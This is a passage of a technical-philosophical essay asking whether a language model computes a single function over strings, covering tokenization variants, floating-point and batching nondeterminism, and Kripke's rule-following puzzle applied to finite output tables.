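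Dong and Qin measured how often re-encoding a model's output changes its tokens. They had four models write answers to addition and school mathematics problems, then compared the tokens each model wrote with the tokens the encoder produced from the same text. Re-encoding changed the tokens of up to 5.2% of answers in any one setting for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, and at most 0.39% for the other three models. At most 0.08% of tokens differed in any setting. In 201 of the 274 places where the sequences differed, the encoder had merged tokens that the model wrote separately.

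The share of affected texts grows with length. If each token had an independent 0.2% chance of causing a mismatch, about a third of 200-token texts would contain at least one. *Look It Up* (2026) quotes a similar figure for Llama 2, 33.6% of 200-token texts, from work by Yan and Murawaki. *Look It Up* describes hiding a message in generated text at one bit per token, so a single extra token shifts all the later bits. To prevent this, the program checks after each token that the sequence keeps its length when decoded and re-encoded. That check is enough for counting bits, but it would miss a/ab, because aa/b also has two tokens.

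Re-encoding also matters if training continues on the model's own output. Dong and Qin show that two models can assign the same probability to every string and still change differently when trained on the same example. They use strings of two letters and two simple models, one that treats each whole string as a token and one that treats each letter as a token. A training step on "ab" changes the ratio between the probabilities of "ba" and "bb" in the first model, unless the two were equally probable. It can't change that ratio in the second model, because it adjusts only the rows used to produce "ab".

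### "Encoder, then network"

One reply to all this is that the function over strings is obvious. Encode the string, look up the row and read off the output:

F(s) = f(encode(s)).

F is a function because the encoder picks one row for each string, even though other spellings of that string have different outputs. F also describes what happens when a user types a prompt and the model produces its first token.

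F describes the rest of the answer less well, because after each token the program normally adds the new ID to the old ones, and the result may be a non-canonical sequence whose row F never uses. To apply F at every step, the program would have to decode and re-encode the whole text each time. Such a program is easy to write, but its outputs could differ from those of the usual one.

F also depends on the encoder, which isn't part of the network. If an engineer reverses the two merge rules in the toy tokenizer, so that a and b merge first, "aab" becomes a/ab. The vocabulary, the weights and the complete table stay the same, but F now uses another row, and the canonical probability of "aab" drops from 0.20 to 0.03. The total probability is still 0.24. For most models, a defender can reasonably answer that the proper encoder is the one that prepared the training data. This answer is less clear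 for models trained on randomly varied tokenizations, a technique that Geh and colleagues describe, or for the labels that software adds around each chat message. According to the Agent Lightning team, different frameworks use different templates for these labels with the same Llama model.

F's outputs are also inconsistent as probabilities of text. In 2024 Vieira and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the", and the model assigned a probability of 0.98 to the token " one", which begins with a space. When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" fell to 0.0000005, and the model's most probable continuation was about "the ills of the world". If these were probabilities of text, the probability of a space followed by "one" would be the probability of the space times the probability of "one" after it, so the second factor couldn't be less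 than 0.98.

A token has to end where the prompt ends. In GPT-2's training data, the proverb had " one" as a single token, and a separate space token hardly ever came before "one". Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, found the same effect in the middle of a word. The model OLMo 2 gave the token "ld" a probability of about 0.0005 after "Hello wor", but gave " world" a probability of 0.03 after "Hello".

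Vieira and colleagues address this by computing how the model continues given that its text starts with the prompt, whatever tokens it used. For the prompt "Hello, worl", their algorithm finds token sequences that spell the prompt and may run past its end only in the last token. GPT-2's vocabulary allows 36,608 of these, but Hello/,/ world alone has 98% of the probability. The algorithm groups the sequences by the character that follows the prompt and adds up the probabilities in each group, so "d" is by far the most likely next character. In practice it keeps only the most probable sequences. Hayase and colleagues have a faster method that considers only the sequences the encoder could produce. They acknowledge that such methods technically give different distributions but expect the differences to be insignificant in practice.

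The proverb isn't a problem for a defender of F, because a program can compute a function that has strange values. But F is then a function that the encoder and network compute together in a single step, and it doesn't give the probabilities of the texts that the model writes.

### "Only tokens"

The opposite reply is that a language model doesn't compute a function over character strings. Vieira and colleagues (2024) write that modern language models are "internally—and mathematically—distributions over token strings". On this view, the complete table fully specifies the function, and only the software around the network handles character strings.

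*Transducing Language Models* (2026) gives this reply some support. It converts the same token model into a model over bytes and one over words by applying a different map to the output each time. A defender of the reply can say that if the network computes a function over strings just because a decoder exists, then it also computes one over bytes, one over words and one for every other map that somebody might write. It seems better to say that the network computes the function over tokens and that the others follow from that function.

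This is right about the network, and it leaves the argument for closure intact. The three candidates aren't rivals in the argument's sense, because their inputs are strings, not token sequences. But the reply is too strong if it means that there are no facts about strings. A chatbot includes a decoder as well as a network, and together they determine how often each text appears on the screen. A description of the chatbot as a function over strings can be correct if it specifies which function is meant and, for the next output, how the program stores the conversation. How much the choice of function matters depends on how differently the network treats two token sequences that spell the same text. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that models often handle sequences the encoder would never produce well.

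## How models behave on non-canonical tokenizations

A transformer's design doesn't guarantee equivalent outputs for every tokenization of a string, but training might bring a model close to equivalence. Researchers have measured how much probability models give to non-canonical tokenizations of a text, and how much a model's answers change when its prompt has a non-canonical tokenization. The models in these studies are fairly small, with at most 27 billion weights. Most are open, because the experiments require access to token IDs and output probabilities.

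### How much probability the other tokenizations hold

Most texts have too many tokenizations to calculate the total probability exactly, so researchers usually estimate it by importance sampling. A program draws tokenizations at random from a distribution whose probabilities it can calculate, divides each one's probability under the model by its chance of being drawn, and averages the results. For example, the three tokenizations of the string "aab" had invented probabilities of 0.20, 0.03 and 0.01. If the program draws them 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, the ratios are 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20. Over many draws they average 0.24, the correct total, but a single draw gives either 0.25 or 0.20.

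In *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, Cao and Rimell (2021) trained an English and a German model on news articles, using the now old Transformer-XL architecture. They took 128 tokenizations of each test document and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a text more probability. Including the extra tokenizations lowered perplexity on English news only from 22.62 to 22.56. The improvement was larger for text unlike the training data, up to 1.9% for abstracts of English scientific papers and 0.9% for German web pages.

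They also looked at words that occur more than once in a document. On held-out news, a word's average loss (the negative logarithm of its probability) was 4.2 at its first occurrence. The loss fell to 2.6 when the word was repeated in the same tokens, but rose to 16.7 when it was repeated in different ones. Some of this increase may arise because the sampled tokenizations are improbable in any context, rather than because the model failed to recognise the word.

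Cao and Rimell's method needs a tokenizer that assigns probabilities to tokenizations, which byte-pair encoding doesn't do. In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023), Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues devised a method that works with any tokenizer. It goes through a text roughly word by word, lists up to 128 tokenizations of each word and picks one at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. They tested the smallest GPT-2, from 2019, and a 2022 version of BLOOM with 1.7 billion weights, both long out of date. The data included news, tweets, speeches, Wikipedia articles, computer code and sentences in several languages. They joined the texts into passages of 800 tokens and drew 30 tokenizations of each passage.

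Chirkova and colleagues compared the logarithms of the canonical and total probabilities. They say the gap is at most 0.5% in most cases, but in their main results this is true of only about half of the sixteen combinations of model and data. The smallest gap was 0.10%, for BLOOM on French and Vietnamese, and the largest was 1.99%, for GPT-2 on transcribed White House speeches. Gaps tended to be larger for text with long, complex words. In the Wikipedia articles, the program's chance of picking the canonical tokenization was above 99.9% for 90% of words, such as "larger", and below half for 0.7% of words, such as "temnospondyls". To check their estimates of the total probability, they added up the probabilities of every tokenization of seven short strings. Nearly all the estimates were close to the exact totals.

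A small gap in log probability per character can be a large factor in the probability of a long passage. GPT-2's gap on Wikipedia was 0.005 bits per character, which adds up to 15 bits over 3,000 characters, so the total probability is 2^15, or about 33,000, times the canonical one. A few rare words are enough to produce this difference, so the canonical tokenization can still be the most probable one for almost every word. A word like "Hypnopaturist", where the canonical tokenization has 0.0004 of the total probability, contributes about 11 bits.

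### Why non-canonical tokenizations can improve answers

Geh and colleagues found that the probability of a string's canonical tokenization is usually close to the total over all its tokenizations, but their evidence comes mostly from strings of a sentence or less. They tested Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, Gemma with 2 billion, and Mamba, a model of a different design, with 130 million. Newer models have replaced all three. The word "Tokens" has 52 tokenizations in Llama 2's vocabulary, and one of them has nearly all the probability. But when the models generated text freely, the share of fully canonical texts fell as the texts got longer. Most of the texts that weren't fully canonical were code or in languages other than English.

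Geh and colleagues also had the models answer multiple-choice questions. The usual method picks the answer whose canonical tokenization is most probable. Geh and colleagues instead estimated each answer's total probability from a limited number of random tokenizations. Accuracy rose by 0.2 to 5.7 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. Llama 2's score on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, rose from 30.8% to 33.1%.

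This seems to conflict with the finding about probabilities, because including non-canonical tokenizations should rarely change which answer comes first if they have almost no probability. However, the improvement appeared with few samples, before the estimates had settled near the true totals, and the researchers chose the number of samples that worked best on separate questions. In a further experiment, they changed the weighting explicitly. They scaled the answers' canonical probabilities to sum to one, did the same for the non-canonical probabilities, and mixed the two sets.

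An example with invented numbers shows the effect.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical probability | 0.0100 | 0.0098 |
| Non-canonical probability | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
| Total probability | 0.01001 | 0.00983 |
| Share of canonical probability | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| Share of non-canonical probability | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Equal mixture of the shares | 0.38 | 0.62 |

The canonical tokenization has over 99% of each answer's probability, so the total probability favours A, as the canonical probability does. The mixture favours B, because converting to shares removes the information about how small the non-canonical probabilities are. If B is correct, the mixture scores better than the total. Non-canonical tokenizations can therefore have very little probability and still divide it usefully between the answers, so the two findings are compatible. The mixture is a further function that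 someone can calculate from the complete table.

Importance sampling is slow because the model has to generate each tokenization token by token. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues, 2025) avoids this step. A program lists the tokenizations that split exactly one canonical token in two, then adds others at random up to a maximum length. The model scores each one in a single pass. Because no tokenization is repeated, the sum of their probabilities can't exceed the true total. With versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 3, the method was 1.4 to 36.5 times as fast as importance sampling with the same number of samples.

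Importance sampling gave the lower estimate in 52% to 83% of cases, depending on the model and data, so it was too low at least that often. This can happen even though the method is right on average, because rare draws with very large ratios may account for much of the average.

Pohl and colleagues found less benefit for question answering than Geh and colleagues did. They tested models on 250 questions from each of three sets, and the canonical probability gave the best accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of model and question set. On one set of science questions, the largest Gemma 3 model scored 93.4% with canonical probabilities and 81.1% with non-canonical ones alone. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the non-canonical tokenizations still carried much of the information about the right answer.

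### Prompts in unusual tokenizations

Zheng, Liu and colleagues' *Broken Tokens?* tests how models respond when the prompt is tokenized non-canonically. It uses 20 sets of questions and tasks and three models, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. All three are instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further on examples of instructions and good responses. They date from 2024, and newer versions have since replaced them. The models received each prompt in its canonical tokenization, in a random finer one, and split into single characters.

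With random tokenizations, Qwen kept 93.4% of its canonical score on average, Llama 87.7% and OLMo 73.1%. When the text was split into single characters, they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. Scores generally fell further as the tokenizations became finer. The gap between Qwen and OLMo was wider on ARC-C, a set of difficult science questions, where random tokenization lowered Qwen's score only from 86.4% to 84.6% but OLMo's from 77.0% to 39.6%.

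For some tasks, a non-canonical tokenization worked better. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so it splits 1000000 into 100/000/0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as 1/000/000, Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting prompts into characters raised its score at matching computer code to a description from 68.6% to 82.9%. These gains are evidence against the view that the model computes a function over strings, since the digits and letters in the prompt were the same under both tokenizations.

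Base models, which haven't had instruction training, did much worse. Given a prompt split into single characters, the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama produced garbled text such as "I aam glade tio hear", even when they seemed to understand the request. Most of the improvement came with the first stage of instruction training. In tests on a smaller Llama model, the improvement depended on marking the instruction and the response as separate turns. Without those markers, the share of common English words in the output dropped from 0.79 to 0.07.

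Base models have this problem even though they seem able to read the words. The base version of Llama 3.1 correctly repeated a word given in a non-canonical tokenization 90.8% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version did so 92.0% of the time. But when asked to pick the misspelled word from a real misspelling and a correctly spelled word in unusual tokens, both versions did about as well as guessing. Zheng and colleagues suggest both versions take the unusual tokens for spelling mistakes. A base model continues text in the style it has seen, so it adds more mistakes, while an instruction-tuned model replies fluently even though it treats the prompt as misspelled.

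### Results from 2026

These tests were mostly in English, but Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) covered 27 languages and six sets of questions in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 and two 2025 models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and changed the tokenization of everything in the prompt except the system prompt and special tokens. The table compares what share of their canonical score models kept in this study and in Zheng and colleagues' study.

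| Model | Test languages | Random tokenization | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | Mostly English | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Mostly English | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | Mostly English | 73.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 27 languages | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 27 languages | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 27 languages | 76.2% | 59.0% |

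Llama 3.1 appears in both studies and lost about twice as much in the multilingual one. The question sets also differ, so language may not explain the whole difference. But within the multilingual study, Ghosh and Jyothi found that models were more sensitive to non-canonical tokenization in languages where the tokenizer normally cuts words into more pieces. They left out nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, because Qwen's canonical tokenization of them is already close to single characters.

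In Zheng and colleagues' study, models with better canonical scores also lost less on non-canonical tokenizations. Ghosh and Jyothi doubt that robustness simply follows from being a stronger model. In their tests, Gemma had higher canonical scores than Qwen3 but lost more when prompts were split into characters. Zheng and colleagues also found that models coped better on short-answer questions than on multiple choice, while Ghosh and Jyothi found the reverse. These conflicts make it hard to predict how the largest current models would do, and none of these studies tested them.

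*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) offers an explanation for why models sometimes handle non-canonical tokenizations well. It reports that models rebuild words internally from single characters, partly through attention between a word's characters in the early layers, and that later reasoning steps depend on the rebuilt words.

The rebuilding doesn't remove every trace of the original tokens. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, gave OLMo 2 the same prompts in different tokenizations and compared the vectors it computed at the end of each prompt. During training, the differences became much smaller in most layers but didn't disappear, and in the final layer the average difference grew.

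Jain and colleagues then had the model answer mathematics and programming problems, always taking the most probable next token so that no choice was random. The answers still varied with the tokenization of the prompt, which was the only possible source of variation apart from small numerical differences between runs. Some tokenizations led to correct solutions that the model had missed with the canonical one, although on easy problems the unusual tokenizations could make results worse.

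### Approximate and exact functions over strings

Ghosh and Jyothi call a model tokenization-invariant if its outputs for any two tokenizations of a string are approximately equal. We can make this more precise with the notation f(t) for the table's output for the token sequence t. Suppose g is a function over strings, and d measures how far apart two outputs are. Then g describes the model to within a tolerance ε if

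d(f(t), g(s)) ≤ ε for every string s and every tokenization t of s in the table.

If ε is zero, this is the exact condition for a function over strings. If ε is small but not zero, g is only an approximation, though possibly a very good one.

Benchmark scores are indirect evidence about ε. The condition applies to every tokenization, but the scores are averages over a few thousand prompts and a handful of random tokenizations of each. An average can be good even if a few tokenizations give completely different outputs.

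Similar scores can also hide changes in individual answers. On ARC-C, Qwen scored 86.4% with canonical tokenizations and 84.6% with random ones, so it got 13.6% and 15.4% of the questions wrong. Its answers changed between right and wrong on only 1.8% of questions if it missed all the same questions again plus some new ones, but on 29% if the two sets of mistakes don't overlap.

Small differences in output can also add up over many steps. If t and u have exactly the same output, and so do u and v, then t and v must agree too, but this doesn't hold when the outputs are only approximately equal. Splitting a canonical prompt into single characters, one token at a time, could barely change the output at each step and still end far from the original output. OLMo's loss of 38% of its score with single-character prompts is compatible with this.

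For many purposes, it is enough to describe the model approximately, as a function from questions to answers, because this description usually predicts what the model does. A teacher who wants to know whether Qwen can answer a science question can ignore the tokens, particularly since an ordinary interface encodes her question canonically.

Exactly computing a function over strings is a stricter standard, and the model fails it if even one string has two tokenizations with non-equivalent outputs. The change in Llama's arithmetic when the digits are regrouped is hard to explain without many such pairs. An approximation doesn't determine which function over strings we should ascribe to the model, because if g is within the tolerance, other functions close to g usually are too. The canonical, total and renormalised probabilities might all fit a loose enough standard.

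Training can improve the approximation. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) reports that models trained on randomly varied tokenizations perform much better on non-canonical input. Ghosh and Jyothi got a similar benefit from a small amount of extra training, even when the added examples were only in English. Both methods change the weights and so produce a new table, and neither guarantees that rows for the same string will agree exactly. Using only the 256 possible bytes as text tokens rules out disagreement, because each string then has just one tokenization and therefore one row.

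## Whether fixed weights give only one table

Premise 2 of the argument for closure requires each row to have a single output, which might not hold even if each string has a single row. The table lists each token's probability, which stays the same whichever token is chosen, so choosing tokens at random is no objection to the premise.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness from sampling, because the code then always picks the most probable token. A model run this way still often gives different answers to the same prompt, because computers round their results and the rounding can vary. A row of the table can therefore have more than one list of probabilities.

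### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating-point form, which resembles scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He gives an example with three digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but the computer can keep only 1250. It rounds like this after every addition, so the total can depend on the order:

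(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0
0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

In the usual 64-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 10^20 are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 to 10^20 gives 10^20 again. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. He also added up eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, shuffling them 10,000 times, and got 102 different totals.

Language models often use much shorter formats. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a common 16-bit format. BF16 has no numbers between 1 and 1.0078125. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets about 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1 gives 1.0078125. If it adds 1 and 0.0016 first, the sum rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1 again. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result for these numbers.

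### What determines the order

A neural network's computation is mostly multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the products, often thousands at a time. A graphics processor (GPU) does this with small programs called kernels, which can split a long sum into parts, compute the parts in parallel and then combine them. Splitting the sum differently changes the order in which the numbers are added.

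Hardware and software both affect which table a network with fixed weights produces. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), software libraries choose between many kernels depending on the type of GPU and the size of the calculation. The GPU's matrix-multiplication circuits also round intermediate results differently from one generation to the next. *Reproducibility* (2026), a page in the manual for the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch, warns that results may differ between releases, between platforms, and between CPUs and GPUs.

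These factors don't explain why the same machine with the same software gives different answers at different times. A common explanation is that the parts of a sum finish in an unpredictable order, which Yuan and colleagues describe as depending on how the GPU schedules its work. Horace He quotes their description and argues that it leaves out the main cause. When he multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical, bit for bit. Running a language model normally involves no operation whose order depends on which part finishes first.

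His own explanation is that servers process requests from many users together, in batches, and kernels adapt to the size of the batch. In a large batch, each of the GPU's cores can handle whole sums. In a small one, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum between several cores. The order of addition for the same prompt can therefore change when the server is busy, even though no text from other users enters the calculation. In one test, He multiplied a row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows. The results for that row differed by up to 1,669, in sums of 4,096 products that could each be as large as a million.

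### From the last digit to a different answer

A small rounding difference affects the text only if two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run with the same prompt and weights gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two runs continued with different words.

From that point on, the model has a different input in each run, so the later texts may have little in common. The evidence against premise 2 is that one row of the table gave two different lists of probabilities. The later differences aren't further evidence, because the two runs are then using different rows. Earlier rows can also give two different lists without affecting the text, if the same token is the most probable in both lists.

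He measured how often the text changes. He asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different completions, and the most common one occurred only 78 times. All of them had the same first 102 tokens, including Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 completions gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other 8 gave "New York City". He then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical.

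Yuan and colleagues studied the effect on test scores by running four models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, on twelve setups that combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. The effect was largest for a small reasoning model from DeepSeek on AIME, a mathematics contest. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the setups was about 9 percentage points with BF16 and zero with FP32. The contest has only 30 problems, so one answer changes the accuracy by more than 3 points. On MATH500, a larger set of problems, the standard deviation with BF16 was only about 1 point, although over 90% of the model's answers differed somewhere in their wording. With FP32, 2.2% still differed. Extra digits make changes rarer but don't rule them out, and calculating in FP32 doubled the memory and time needed.

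These models are no longer current, but *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) finds the same problem in other open models. It compares BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, on the same hardware. Repeated runs in the same format were identical to the last bit, but switching formats changed the text for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and the test. For one small model, 59 of 100 answers to school mathematics problems differed. In 30 of those 59, the top two tokens had exactly the same score in BF16 at the point where the texts first differed, so the choice of "most probable token" depended on a tie-breaking rule.

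Different text can still give the same result. When a Qwen model with 3 billion weights wrote programs, only 26.2% of them had the same text in both formats, but 97.6% had the same test outcome. On the mathematics problems, however, 19% of its answers changed between right and wrong.

Rounding the outputs more coarsely does not guarantee a single table, because nearly equal values can lie on either side of a rounding boundary, as when 0.4999 rounds to 0 and 0.5001 rounds to 1. Du and colleagues tried rounding the tokens' scores before comparing them, and it had no effect on how often the formats agreed. Repeating the network's last step in FP32 when the top two scores were almost equal worked better. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of identical answers by 22 to 36 percentage points, but many answers still differed.

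### Exact function, implementation and service

"The function that the network computes" could mean three things. It could be the function given by the network's formulas and weights in exact arithmetic, or the function that one fully specified implementation computes, including its rounding. It could also be the behaviour of a deployed service, such as a company's chatbot. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), a paper on proving that networks are safe, the first is the "theoretical" network and the other two are kinds of "deployed" network.

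| | What determines it | Outputs for one token sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact function | Weights and formulas | One list of exact numbers |
| Fully specified implementation | Also the number format, every rounding rule and the order of every operation | One list of rounded numbers |
| Deployed service | Also traffic, the choice of machine and changes to the software | Possibly several lists |

The exact function has only one table because a formula with fixed numbers gives one value for each input. Most of its entries have endless digits, but a computer can calculate them to any desired accuracy. This holds only if the weights stay fixed. Du and colleagues note that software often converts a model's published weights to another format before running it. If this conversion rounds any of the weights, the exact function may change.

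A fully specified implementation also has only one table. Park, Park and Hwang (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers*, define floating-point addition as taking the exact sum and rounding it to the nearest available number, with a fixed rule for ties. Multiplication works the same way. So each operation has exactly one result, and if we know which operations the machine performs and in what order, so does the whole calculation. (A hardware fault could still cause a different output, but it only counts as a fault relative to the program that the machine was supposed to run.)

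The specification has to include more than people usually publish. It must determine how the kernels split every sum, which may mean listing the type and number of GPUs, the software version and the batch size. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that ONNX, a file format for exchanging networks, doesn't contain enough of these details. Two engineers may therefore get different tables from the same ONNX file.

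Even the full specification of a server's program doesn't determine one output for each token sequence. He explains that the server can be deterministic, giving the same outputs whenever it gets exactly the same set of requests, and still be unpredictable for each user, who doesn't know what others are asking. We could restore premise 2 by treating the whole batch as the input. If a server for the three-token network handles one or two requests at a time, its table then has 12 + 12 × 12 = 156 rows instead of 12.

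To get back to a table for single token sequences, let S(t, B) be the list of probabilities that the server gives for the sequence t when it processes t as part of the batch B. The server computes a function of t alone only if

S(t, B) = S(t, B′) for all batches B and B′ that contain t.

This condition has the same form as the one for a function over strings, which required that the outputs not depend on the spelling. Here they must not depend on the batch. Batch-invariant kernels satisfy this by design. In He's tests with a smaller model, a server with these kernels took 42 seconds to handle 1,000 requests, instead of the usual 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another program for running language models, built its deterministic mode on the same work. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a measurement in which this mode reduced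 the number of tokens per second by up to 52%. Researchers are looking for faster methods. *CoRun* (2026) avoids replacing most ordinary kernels, because most of them already give a token the same result at any position in a batch, provided the batch's shape stays the same.

Batch-invariant kernels aren't enough to give one table if a service uses several kinds of hardware or its software changes. Anthropic runs its Claude models on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and in August and September 2025 three overlapping faults affected their answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, one fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a few users saw Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English questions. This fault did not affect other companies' platforms that offered the models. InfoQ (2025) reports that another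 fault, which sent requests to the wrong servers, affected 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour. Anthropic attributed all three faults to its infrastructure, so a table based on the model's name alone would not have shown them.

Szász and colleagues handle unpredictable environments by defining the output as the set of all results with a probability above zero. With such a set in each row, premise 2 is true again. But the table then describes a particular collection of machines and how they might be used, as well as the network.

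### Rounding as an error or as part of the function

Engineers often speak of "rounding error", which suggests that the network computes the exact function and the machine only approximates it. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes PyRAT, a program for proving that a network's outputs stay within safe limits. PyRAT also treats the exact function as the one the network computes, and for each operation it calculates lower and upper bounds that are sure to contain the exact result.

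One reason to favour this view is that it explains what different implementations have in common. An engineer who moves a model from one GPU to another normally thinks of it as the same model, and the outputs mostly agree because both machines approximate the same exact function. Yuan and colleagues found that higher precision makes the outputs agree more often. If rounding were part of the function, there would be no obvious reason to regard FP32 as more accurate than BF16.

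But the function that the weights define in exact arithmetic can be a poor description of what a network does. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes a network that depends on rounding. Its layers only multiply and add, so in exact arithmetic the whole stack is equivalent to a single linear layer. With ordinary training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, such a network reached a test accuracy of 92%. The researchers then made the numbers inside the network extremely small. The software replaced anything below about 10^−38 with zero, which made the calculation nonlinear. They trained the network to use this effect by trying small random changes to the weights, and its accuracy rose to 96.7%. The same weights would give a linear function in exact arithmetic, so it would be odd to call the rounding an error here.

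Park and colleagues prove that exact and rounded transformers can differ in more general ways. If a transformer has no means of representing word order, then in exact arithmetic, rearranging the input tokens only rearranges the outputs. With rounding, the total of a sum can depend on the order of its terms, and the researchers use this to build transformers that respond to word order after all. (Precision also matters in theorems about inputs of unlimited length.)

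Szász and colleagues show that someone could exploit such differences. In exact arithmetic and in the 64-bit format, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 1, but FP32 rounds away the 1 and gives 0. A network containing a calculation of this kind can behave differently depending on how the machine does arithmetic. It might be safe in exact arithmetic but harmful on a particular machine, so a proof about the exact function wouldn't protect its users.

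Ordinary networks are probably much closer to their exact functions than these examples are. OpenAI's researchers needed an unusual training method because the standard one ignores this rounding near zero when it calculates how to adjust the weights, so it can't train a network to exploit the rounding. For most purposes, the exact function is a good approximate description of a trained language model. It is less reliable for predicting a long answer word for word, since rounding can decide a near-tie between two possible next words and so change everything that follows.

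The argument for closure doesn't require us to choose between the two views. If the table lists a particular implementation's outputs, the exact function will usually conflict with many rows in the last few digits, so it isn't a rival in the argument's sense. Someone who calls those digits errors is judging the outputs by the exact function, much as people judge a calculator by addition. Two implementations that round differently aren't rivals either if their outputs differ in even one row, because that row distinguishes them.

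## Functions that match the whole table and differ beyond it

Suppose we have fixed the inputs and the implementation, so each row of the table has exactly one output. Under Premise 3 of the argument for closure, the function we ascribe to the network has exactly the table's inputs as its domain. But people who say that a calculator adds seem to ascribe to it a function that also covers numbers too long for its display. A continuation of the table is a function that matches it on every row and also has values for further inputs.

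Infinitely many functions match any given finite table. Let x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on be distinct inputs that aren't in the table, and let a and b be two different outputs. For each k, one function matches the table, gives b for xₖ, and gives a for every other input outside the table. These functions are all different, because each gives b for a different input outside the table.

These continuations are artificial, but the toy table with the tokens a, b and c has at least two natural ones. If we read the tokens as 0, 1 and 2, the table gives the sum of one or two tokens modulo 3. For longer sequences, we could add up all the tokens or only the last two, again modulo 3.

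| Input | Sum of all tokens | Sum of the last two |
|---|---|---|
| b b (in the table) | c | c |
| b b b (not in the table) | a | c |
| c a b (not in the table) | a | b |

Both continuations match all twelve rows.

### Quus beyond every disposition

Kripke's sceptic uses a continuation against the dispositional theory of meaning, which says that what a speaker means depends on how she is disposed to respond. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this disposition to the fragility of a glass, which would shatter if someone hit it with a rock, even if no one ever does. Similarly, a speaker means plus if she would give the sum of any two numbers when asked. She would answer 125 for 68 + 57, so the theory rules out the basic form of quus.

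Kripke's objection is that her dispositions run out. If the numbers were large enough, she would shrug, or die of old age before the questioner had finished reading them out. The version of quus that differs from plus only for numbers like these, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "skaddition", is:

x * y = x + y, if x and y are small enough for her to have any disposition to add them;
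x * y = 5, otherwise.

Every answer she is disposed to give fits both addition and skaddition. She might say that she works like an adding machine, which adds. Kripke's answer, as the lecture notes *Wittgenstein's Conventionalism and Its Kripke Interpretation* summarise it, is that a machine is also finite, so the same problem arises for it.

A complete table rules out basic quus but not skaddition, which is defined to differ from addition only beyond the last row, wherever that is. Suppose a network always gives the correct sum of any two numbers of up to 400 digits. Its table rules out a version of quus that first differs from plus at 10^300, but not one that first differs at 10^400, which has 401 digits. A network with a longer window might have a table large enough to rule out any given version, but other versions would differ from plus only beyond that table's rows.

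A complete table leaves no more tests to run. If there is a fact about whether this network computes addition or skaddition, the network's outputs don't determine it.

### Nultiplication

In 1984 Kripke gave lectures that applied this kind of argument to machines. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) describes one of them from a transcript, since Kripke hadn't published it. The lecture was about functionalism, the view that a mental state depends on what it does, not on what it is made of. In the version Kripke discusses most directly, mental states are like the states of a computer program. A mechanical adder carries a one by turning a gear and an electronic adder does it with a pulse, but both are at the same step of the program.

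A functionalist then has to say what makes a program count as multiplying. To show why this is difficult, Burgess defines "nultiplication":

x nultiplied by y = x × y, if x and y are both less than N;
x nultiplied by y = 0, otherwise.

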